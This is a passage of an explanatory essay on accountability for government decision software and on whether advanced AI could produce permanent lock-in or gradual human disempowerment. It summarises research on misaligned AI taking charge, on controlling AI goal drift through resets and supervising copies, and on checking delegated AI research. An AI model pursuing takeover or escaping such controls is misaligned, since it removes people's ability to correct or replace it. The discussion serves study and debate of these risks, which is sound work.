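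Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use hiring software to commission an independent bias audit each year and post a summary online. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. This does not prove that the other 373 broke the law, because the law applies only if software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers make that assessment themselves, so violations of a law like this are almost impossible to count.

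In *Dynamic Algorithmic Service Agreements Perspective*, Rakova and Kahn (2019) propose continuous auditing. Civil rights groups, school boards or other outsiders would write small programs that check each result as a user receives it. One such program could measure how much effort a user must make before a recommendation system detects that her preferences have changed. Rakova and Kahn describe the idea as work in progress.

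### A random share of cases decided without the system

The benefits office could also gather evidence year-round by having caseworkers decide a random share of claims without the software. These cases would expose errors and provide a fair benchmark for rival procedures.

Suppose the office decides 5% of its 800 flagged claims blind, mixed in with unflagged ones as before, which gives it 40 comparisons a year. In 10 of them, investigators confirm that the claimant was eligible, so the software was wrong in 25% of them. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 14% to 40%. The software could therefore have made about 110 to 320 wrong recommendations among all 800 flagged claims.

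This is enough to rule out both of the office's earlier scenarios, in which 8.75% or 52.5% of the recommendations were wrong, but not to determine whether the software meets the office's own standard. At the threshold of 0.8, fewer than 20% of the people the software flags should be eligible if the scores are accurate. The observed 25% is higher, but 20% is well inside the interval. The office would need about 250 comparisons with the same result to show that the software falls short. At 40 comparisons a year, that would take more than six years, and the supplier will probably have changed the software by then.

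Deciding a larger share of the flagged claims blind makes the estimate more precise. A 20% share gives 160 comparisons a year, and an observed rate of 25% would then have an interval of about 19% to 32%. At 40 minutes a file, the work on flagged claims rises from 27 hours a year to 107. Deciding the unflagged claims and investigating disagreements take additional time.

Public agencies already check random samples of finished cases. The US tax agency audits a random sample of returns as well as those its scoring formula selects, and uses the results to improve the formula. US states have to reinvestigate random samples of both paid and refused unemployment claims. But always deciding a share of live benefit claims without the software still seems to be mostly a proposal.

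Some people will think it unfair that a lottery determines which method the office uses for a claim. But as long as nobody knows which method is better, the office isn't knowingly putting anyone at a disadvantage. Doctors accept random assignment in clinical trials when they don't know which treatment is better. Every claimant also gets a lawful decision and a right to appeal.

This defence weakens as the results come in. If 10 of 40 flagged claimants were eligible, perhaps 190 of the other 760 were too. The office can't keep refusing those people to get a better estimate. It has to reopen their files, and a plan for comparison cases should specify in advance what result would trigger this.

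### Expiry dates and scheduled decisions about the target

Most procedures continue until somebody decides to end them. With an expiry date, an office's permission to use a piece of software would lapse after a fixed period, such as four years, unless a named authority renewed it. Keeping the software would then also require a decision.

Renewal is a good time for managers or legislators to reconsider whether the software should be predicting false claims at all, and to revisit its threshold for refusing a claim. If they now thought a wrongful refusal was nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, rather than four times, the threshold would have to rise from 0.8 to 0.9. Without a scheduled renewal, the software might never be updated to reflect such a change in values.

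Current rules require periodic checks, but expiry dates for individual systems remain mostly a proposal. Canada reviews its directive every two years and requires scheduled updates of impact assessments. American agencies must certify each year that any waiver from OMB's safeguards is still valid. OMB's memo on AI use sets an expiry date, five years after the memo was issued, for a council of officials who coordinate AI policy, but not for the systems.

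The uncertainty is a drawback, because a supplier may invest less in software that it could lose in four years, and staff may not bother to learn it properly. But a fixed date is easier to plan for than a sudden court ruling, and the authority could announce its decision a year ahead. Claimants face less risk because their entitlement comes from legislation and continues whatever software the office uses.

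A more serious problem is that renewal can become a formality. If the office has no other way to process 10,000 claims, the authority will renew the software however badly it performs. An expiry date can lead to replacement only if the office has comparison cases to judge the software by and people who could take over its work.

### A duty to stop systems that fail

OMB's memo on AI use requires agencies to "safely discontinue" any use of "high-impact" AI that does not follow minimum practices. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training and a chance for people to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following them.

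This duty counters the temptation to keep running a defective system until it is convenient to fix. It began under the previous administration, when one commenter questioned whether OMB had the power to impose it. OMB (2024) replied that the AI in Government Act supported the requirement.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if meeting it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that can no longer work without a system is the most likely to qualify, so dependence on the software becomes a reason to exempt it from the rules. The memo puts some pressure on agencies by requiring them to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary where the law allows.

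Enforcement depends on the government policing itself, because the memo gives the public no rights. The gaps in the 2025 federal inventory, described earlier, date from before the deadline, so they show how much agencies still had to do but can't be used to count how many later broke the rule.

### Fallback capacity and a second supplier

An agency can stop a system safely only if it has another way to decide. This fallback capacity consists of the staff, skill, records and legal authority needed to decide without the software. For higher-impact systems, Canada's directive requires plans for continuing to operate when the software is unavailable. But such a plan may cover only outages, for example by keeping a backup copy of the software, which would not help an office that wants to stop using it.

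The office could test this capacity with a drill, switching off the score for one ordinary week a year and deciding about 190 claims without it. This would take nearly 130 hours, at 40 minutes per claim. Caseworkers might discover that letters can't go out without a score, or that the housing department's software rejects any file that lacks one. Many hospitals already rehearse working on paper in case their electronic records fail, and in 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Drills for benefit decisions appear to be only an idea so far.

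Fallback staff are expensive, and a finance department will ask why it should pay people to do work that a program does faster. The case for keeping them depends partly on the cost of rehiring. The benefits office faced a bill of 4 million for hiring and training caseworkers. If spending an extra 200,000 a year had kept enough experienced people to halve that bill, the office would have spent 2 million over ten years and broken even only if it left the software. In the meantime, these employees can decide the comparison cases, review flagged claims properly and train new staff, which also keeps their skills from fading. An office that is confident it will never need to leave the software has a weaker case for paying them, though after ten years without comparison cases it would have little basis for that confidence.

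A second supplier also reduces dependence, because the office can move work to it if the first raises its prices or shuts down. This costs more, since the office pays for two contracts and two sets of training. American policy encourages competition between suppliers but does not generally require an agency to run two models side by side, so running two remains a proposal. Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a second model protects better against a supplier's demands than against errors.

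Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, provide evidence on the value of alternatives by comparing the histories of ad blockers, recommendation systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of its Chrome browser that limited what ad blockers could do. Firefox kept the older design, so the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there, but Chrome users have to change browsers to use it fully. With spam filtering, by contrast, inboxes improved but people lost most of their organised ability to challenge how filters worked. Four cases can't establish a general law, and Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that better technology explains part of what happened.

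They see a similar risk in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI agents to other software. A shared standard should make it easier to replace one model with another. But technology companies control the board that governs the protocol, and organisations representing users have no formal place on it. An office with two suppliers could still depend on a single standard it has no say in.

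### Two systems that governments withdrew

In August 2020, England abandoned an algorithm for school grades within days of releasing its results. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel A-level exams, which largely determine university admission. Teachers sent the exams regulator, Ofqual, a predicted grade and a ranking for every student in each subject. Ofqual's algorithm then assigned grades based mostly on the rankings and each school's past results. It lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. A strong student at a school with weak results could lose a university place because of how earlier students had done.

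Ofqual published the results on 13 August. After protests, the government announced on 17 August that students would receive their teachers' grade unless the algorithm's was higher.

The government could act so quickly because the fallback already existed. Ofqual had a teacher's grade on file for every student, so nobody had to hire staff or reconstruct records. People could also compare each student's two grades and see the algorithm's effects immediately. Ministers had the authority to stop it, and because this was its first year, no organisation had come to rely on it. Withdrawing the algorithm still led to the kind of grade inflation it was meant to prevent. The share of top grades (A or A*) rose from about 28% to 38%, and universities had to find room for many more students who now qualified.

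Poland's software for sorting job seekers into categories, described in the previous section, had been running for much longer when the government withdrew it. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a minister could not decide by regulation what data the sorting used, because the constitution required legislation. The ruling set a deadline, and in 2019 the government abolished the categories instead of passing new rules to keep them. Local offices could manage without the categories because they still employed advisers who met job seekers in person.

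## Whether lock-in could become permanent

Governments gave up England's grading algorithm, the Polish categories and Robodebt after protests or court cases. A decision procedure would be permanent only if nobody ever again had both the power and the wish to change it. Some philosophers and AI researchers think advanced AI could produce that situation. In one version of the argument, somebody deliberately sets a society's course permanently. In the other, people lose their influence without anyone intending it, because one organisation after another finds it cheaper to manage without them.

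### From costly to impossible

The benefits office could replace its risk score for 9 million, so the cost protects the procedure only while the legislature prefers to spend the money on other things. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call disempowerment permanent only when authority over important decisions has passed to AI systems, people's agency has worn away, and the realistic ways of restoring it have disappeared. Delegation alone doesn't meet these conditions, because people may still have the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

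A society might also keep a procedure forever even though its rulers could change it at any time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, therefore defines lock-in by what is likely to happen rather than by what anyone is able to do. A feature of the long-term future is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before and much less afterwards. "Value lock-in" means that all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than before and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. Unlike lock-in in economics, this kind does not require a switching cost, since it can last simply because rulers never want to change course.

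### Institutions run by AI

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument has three premises:

1. AGI would make it possible to store a detailed set of goals indefinitely without losing any of it.
2. With enough investment, people could build AI systems that pursue those goals, and could keep the systems' goals from changing.
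3. An institution staffed by such systems, once it had uncontested military and economic power, could withstand nearly everything that has brought down earlier regimes.

"AGI and Lock-in" concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution based on artificial general intelligence, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. This is a claim about feasibility, and the paper says little about how likely anyone is to set one up.

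The first premise concerns memory. Writing preserved the Bible, but nobody can ask its authors what they think of a new technology. People could ask a stored AI system, or perhaps one day a digital copy of a human brain, about cases that its makers never imagined. Keeping it safe would be relatively easy. Suppose ten sites each hold a copy, each site has a 1% chance of losing its copy in a given year, and the institution replaces lost copies every January. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or about one in 100 trillion over a million years. The calculation assumes that the sites fail independently, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could still destroy every copy.

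The second premise is harder to establish, because nobody has yet solved the alignment problem, which is how to make sure that an advanced AI system pursues the goals its designers intended. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem. The institution could make do with AI of roughly human ability and spend as long as it liked on testing, because it could forbid anyone to use a faster, less reliable rival system. If people build ever more capable AI without solving the problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI would end up in charge and ordinary politics would not return.

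A system that starts with the right goals may also change them as it learns. The proposed solution is to keep returning to the original version of the system. For a hard case, the institution would start a fresh copy, give it only the information it needed, and perhaps present the facts to several copies in different orders to see whether they agreed. It would also reset working systems often and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. If a philosophical argument kept changing the systems' views, the institution could keep them from encountering it, or even halt technological and social change.

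For the third premise, the paper reviews what has ended past regimes. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders die, and their successors want something else. New technologies help new values spread, as the printing press did for Protestantism. Soldiers and officials join a coup or decline to stop one. A world institution would have no foreign enemies, and its AI staff would not age or desert. It could also afford to watch everyone else if computing became cheap enough. The paper roughly estimates that renting the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, a full-time AI observer for each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. If the price fell a hundredfold, the total would be $7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues think that far less surveillance would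 probably be enough.

They consider the first and third premises solid and the second somewhat less certain, because they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a society that lasts for millions of years on Earth, since it could avoid change by stagnating completely. Leaving aside the possibility of meeting aliens, they think a society that lasts for a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible.

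Ordinary lock-in matters to this argument because of its effect on staff. A benefits office that replaces its caseworkers with software loses people who might refuse an unlawful order, leak a document or quietly bend a bad rule. If tax offices, courts and armies do the same, a future ruler has fewer people to persuade. But replacing staff with software doesn't give an office unchallengeable power or goals that survive every software update. A supplier can alter today's software in an afternoon, and voters can change the law behind it.

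### MacAskill's "persistent path-dependence"

The philosopher Will MacAskill builds on this argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He is responding to the view that the effects of what we do now fade over time, so only preventing human extinction can predictably affect the distant future. He calls an effect persistently path-dependent if it could easily not have happened, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is likely to be. He prefers this idea to lock-in because there is no sharp line between a locked-in state and a very persistent one.

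Some of his mechanisms would give people more control over what comes after them. AGI could enforce a constitution, and the original version of the AGI could be consulted to interpret it, as if Americans could ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant. Rulers could live indefinitely, as biological people or as digital copies. People could choose the values of the beings they create, so a dictatorship could have citizens who sincerely support it and would need no secret police. People might also lock in their own beliefs, for example by making themselves permanently certain of a religion.

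Other mechanisms would remove the causes of upheaval. Once a society had discovered nearly every possible technology, no invention would upset it. Power might become highly concentrated. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that whoever first settled a star system could keep it forever.

A ruler would not need all of this at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then for another 40. Seventeen periods, each twice as long as the last, add up to 1.3 million years. If each period carried a 10% chance of failure, the government would have only about a 17% chance of surviving them all. If the chance of failure began at 10% and halved each period, its chance of surviving them all would be about 81%. So escape velocity requires each period to make the next one much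 safer, which past dictators have rarely managed for long.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. That could happen in very different ways. If the far future will be either excellent (worth 100) or worthless (worth 0), with even odds, the variance is 2,500. Events this century could move the odds to 79:21 in either direction, which would reduce the variance to 1,659, about a third less. Alternatively, there could be a one-in-three chance that this century settles the outcome completely and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing, which would also reduce the variance by a third on average.

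He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his own judgement, not a calculation, and it depends on a rapid transition. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of the paper, he puts the chance of an "intelligence explosion" beginning within ten years at over one in three. He means a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI, so that several of these mechanisms arrive almost together.

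### Rivals, changing values and very long forecasts

The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical of an earlier version of the argument, which MacAskill made in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson points out that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it keeps changing and eventually stops working properly.

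Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's paper, which came out a year later, contains a partial answer. An AI institution would have a copy of its original system to consult, whereas a city can't consult its founders. This weakens Hanson's analogy but doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the stored goal is to support people who are out of work, and the original system predates delivery apps. To decide whether a courier with no orders is out of work, the system must first learn what an app courier is, and the explanation it gets may determine its answer. Finnveden and colleagues admit that necessary information could introduce drift or ambiguity this way. Their fallback is to choose an option that is safe but not ideal, or to prevent new situations from arising. Preventing new situations would make a society stable, but its members would give up nearly everything else they might want.

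Hanson's other main objection is that he can easily imagine many immortal powers competing with one another. He thinks the only scenario that comes close to producing a single permanent ruler is an AI system very quickly becoming more capable than everyone else combined, and he doubts this will happen. A reader of MacAskill's 2025 summary similarly asked whether conflict between immortal institutions would lead to natural selection instead of a settled future.

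MacAskill's paper describes routes to permanent lock-in that need no single ruler. Two countries could build a treaty into all their military and police AI, provided each could verify what the other's systems would do. Permanent defence-dominance would also let rivals coexist without conquering one another. But as MacAskill notes, every past period of defence-dominance was temporary. Castles, for example, stopped protecting their owners once guns improved. Space settlement might be different, but that is speculation about technology nobody has seen.

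Forecasts for millions of years are also very hard to justify. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution's risk of collapse must average no more than about one in 1.4 million a year. At one in 100,000 a year, which would seem extremely safe by historical standards, its chance is less than 0.01%. Nobody can estimate such small risks from a few thousand years of recorded history. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or its civilisation in a century. At that rate, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a million years with its civilisation intact, so a lasting institution would have to be much sturdier than humanity. They argue that it could be, because AI does not catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if volcanic dust blocked out the sun.

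Their strongest reply to such doubts is that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the probability is 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. But this assumes that states with no way out exist, which Hanson doubts.

The longest forecasts matter little to most people alive today. If nobody could change a procedure for two hundred years, it would be permanent for the claimants it affected, whether or not it could survive a catastrophe such as an asteroid impact.

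### A route that nobody intends

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without a dictator, a coup or any sudden advance in AI. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them responsive. People act on them explicitly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems implicitly depend on human labour and thought.
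3. If AI reduces this dependence, both kinds of control become weaker, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can make the others worse.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes. They might not even be able to secure what they need to survive.

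People have implicit control over a government when it needs them as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Even if it holds no elections, it has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives off taxes on AI profits to today's "rentier" states, which live off oil and can take less notice of their citizens. Most of an economy's responsiveness to people is also implicit, since they can buy what they want largely because somebody needs their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output.

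People could lose this influence without anyone becoming poorer at first. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which people spend 90. Decades later it produces 10,000, of which people spend 500, and AI-run firms spend the rest buying computing equipment and other things from each other. People are more than five times as rich, but their share of spending has fallen from 90% to 5%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

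Competition drives lock-in because it puts anyone who keeps people in charge at a disadvantage. Imagine two equally large groups of firms. One requires human approval for important decisions and grows by 3% a year, while the other leaves those decisions to AI and grows by 5%. After fifty years, the first group has only 28% of the market, although none of its firms has gone bankrupt or changed its policy. Investors would probably speed this up by moving their money to the faster-growing firms. Governments face military rivals, so a country that keeps people in charge of defence may worry about falling behind one that doesn't.

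This pressure is weaker for a benefits office, which has no competitors and can't lose its claimants. The pressure there comes from the budget, because experienced caseworkers cost money every year and the office may never need to work without its software.

The shift would probably start with people who use AI, not with AI working alone. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI assistants will first outcompete people who work without AI. If the assistants distort those people's beliefs or values, important work could move away from human values while humans are still doing part of it. Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) focuses more on lost skills. In his account, executives and consumers hand over decisions to AI, and people gradually lose abilities they now take for granted. He does not think misaligned AI is the root cause.

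Much of the evidence for the third claim comes from the lock-in of decision procedures. Neither Robodebt's department nor the benefits office had the staff to do the work by hand. But a court could still stop Robodebt, and the judges, lawyers and ministers involved were all human. For disempowerment to become permanent, AI would have to replace people in nearly all the institutions that could intervene, and people would have to fail to use their remaining power before they lost it. The loss would also have to last through any later events that might reverse it, such as a war, a shortage or a change of opinion.

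### Would people see it coming?

Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to fail because pressure in one area spreads to the others. For example, voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend some of their profits on lobbying and changing public opinion.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* praises much of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, including its point that cultures have survived only if they kept people economically productive. But it argues that the convincing versions of the paper's argument depend on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining power over everyone else. If AI systems do what their owners want, it says, people could keep control of the economy without working. They could live on income from capital and have AI invest that capital for them, as venture capitalists do for clients today.

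Defenders of the argument answer that wages are more secure than savings. Somebody who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas somebody who lives entirely on dividends depends on the state to enforce her property rights. They also expect an institution's AI to serve the institution rather than any particular person in it, much as Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name although he has almost no say in how it is spent.

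Historical support for that comparison is uncertain. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, recalled that English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings, likewise, became figureheads. Critics reply that kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a war against Parliament and was executed. The aristocrats better support Kulveit's side, because they lost influence even though they kept their property. In both cases, however, power passed to other people, who also needed food, wages and laws.

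A more hopeful objection is that AI could improve people's judgement enough to prevent the problem. If a government planned to automate its courts, voters could ask an AI adviser how this would affect their influence in thirty years, and then reject the plan. AI might also help opponents reach agreements. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that countries with different values could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, so that neither side would have to trust the other to keep its word.

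This would help only if the advice were right and people acted on it. In the experiments described earlier, chatbots improved people's answers when the chatbots were right and made them worse when the chatbots were wrong. Nobody will get feedback on a thirty-year forecast until it is too late to use it. Even with good advice, two countries might both know that slowing down would be better for them and still fail to agree on how to share the gains. Some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich for life and AI takes over afterwards.

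In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit replies to proposals of this sort that people who study one system tend to assume another will solve the problem. Economists look to the state to redistribute income, and others look to culture to restrain the state. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but AI reduces all these systems' need for people at the same time. Redistribution, for example, replaces people's economic influence with dependence on the government. Kulveit's argument shows that a list of separate safeguards isn't a plan, but not that all the safeguards will fail together.

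Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit's account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so he expects the future to branch or even reverse. The events in earlier sections partly support him. Dutch campaigners stopped SyRI in court, and 171 Uber drivers brought about an €825 million fine. But these challenges succeeded through courts and regulators staffed by people, some took years, and the systems were a small part of each country's government or economy. They are evidence that resistance works now, but weaker evidence that it would work in a society where AI also wrote the laws and prepared the judges' rulings. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that the outcome is inevitable, and believe people can still intervene.

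### AI systems that do AI research

AI development is itself becoming an example of delegated high-stakes work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company was assessing its own work and used its own models to make the ratings. An outsider might draw the line between leading and assisting differently.

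The work matters to both arguments because it shapes the systems that other organisations will delegate their decisions to. Finnveden and colleagues' second premise depends on someone understanding what goals an AI system has. If AI also does more of the work of checking those goals, people may rely on the systems being checked for the results. Competition is also unusually direct here, since a company that waited for people to check every step could fall behind one that didn't.

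But the 26% figure measures delegation, not lock-in. The staff who supervise Claude can presumably still reject its work or take a project back. Anthropic could check this with the benefits office's tests, such as planting errors in some of Claude's projects. It could also estimate how long its researchers would need to take over the delegated work. If that time grew from weeks to years while the delegated share kept rising, Anthropic would be losing its fallback capacity even if every project still had a human supervisor.

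### Proposed remedies and their limits

Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to begin by measuring human influence. They suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and whether legislation is becoming too complex for people to understand. For a benefits system, one could add the share of claims that an office is able to decide without its software. Such measures might show that human influence is falling, but nobody knows at what level the loss would become irreversible.

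They also propose direct limits on AI, which they call stopgaps. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions or restrict AI's ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue could pay for people to stay in important roles. Each measure means giving up something valuable, and the more is given up, the more companies gain by evading it. If only one country adopts strict limits, it may protect its own citizens while richer, more automated countries come to dominate the world. In the example of the two groups of firms, a tax that reduced the faster group's growth to 3% would remove its advantage, but only if every major economy imposed the tax.

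Other proposals would strengthen people's influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for an individual's interests. A claimant's delegate might contest the refusal of her claim within minutes, free of charge. But it would have to be faithful to her, and if the office answered with its own AI, the dispute could soon become too complicated for her or a caseworker to follow. More democracy may not be enough either, since voters whose opinions AI has shaped could vote to hand more decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and that making individual AI systems obey their designers will not be enough. They call for research on how to keep a whole society of people and AI responsive to human interests.

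Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think some stability could be good. A society might want to protect basic rights for a very long time, or prevent anyone from using weapons that could end civilisation. They suggest that an institution could block all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Its AI would then protect the procedure for changing the rules instead of any particular rule. But the same technology could serve a dictator, and a mistake about who may vote, or on what, could last as long as the institution.

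In his 2022 book, MacAskill described a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He favoured political experiments, keeping options open, and a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which a society safe from catastrophe works out what it values before doing anything irreversible.

Hanson agrees with MacAskill about experiments but thinks the rest of the proposal could cause the problem it is meant to solve. A body strong enough to hold off competition for centuries would also be strong enough to impose its own values, a risk he says MacAskill never considers. Hanson would rather accept competition, although he concedes that it too may eventually make values converge. The benefits office could put an expiry date on its software because a legislature above it could refuse to renew it. A world authority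 would have nobody above it, so an expiry date would bind it only if others kept enough power to enforce the date.
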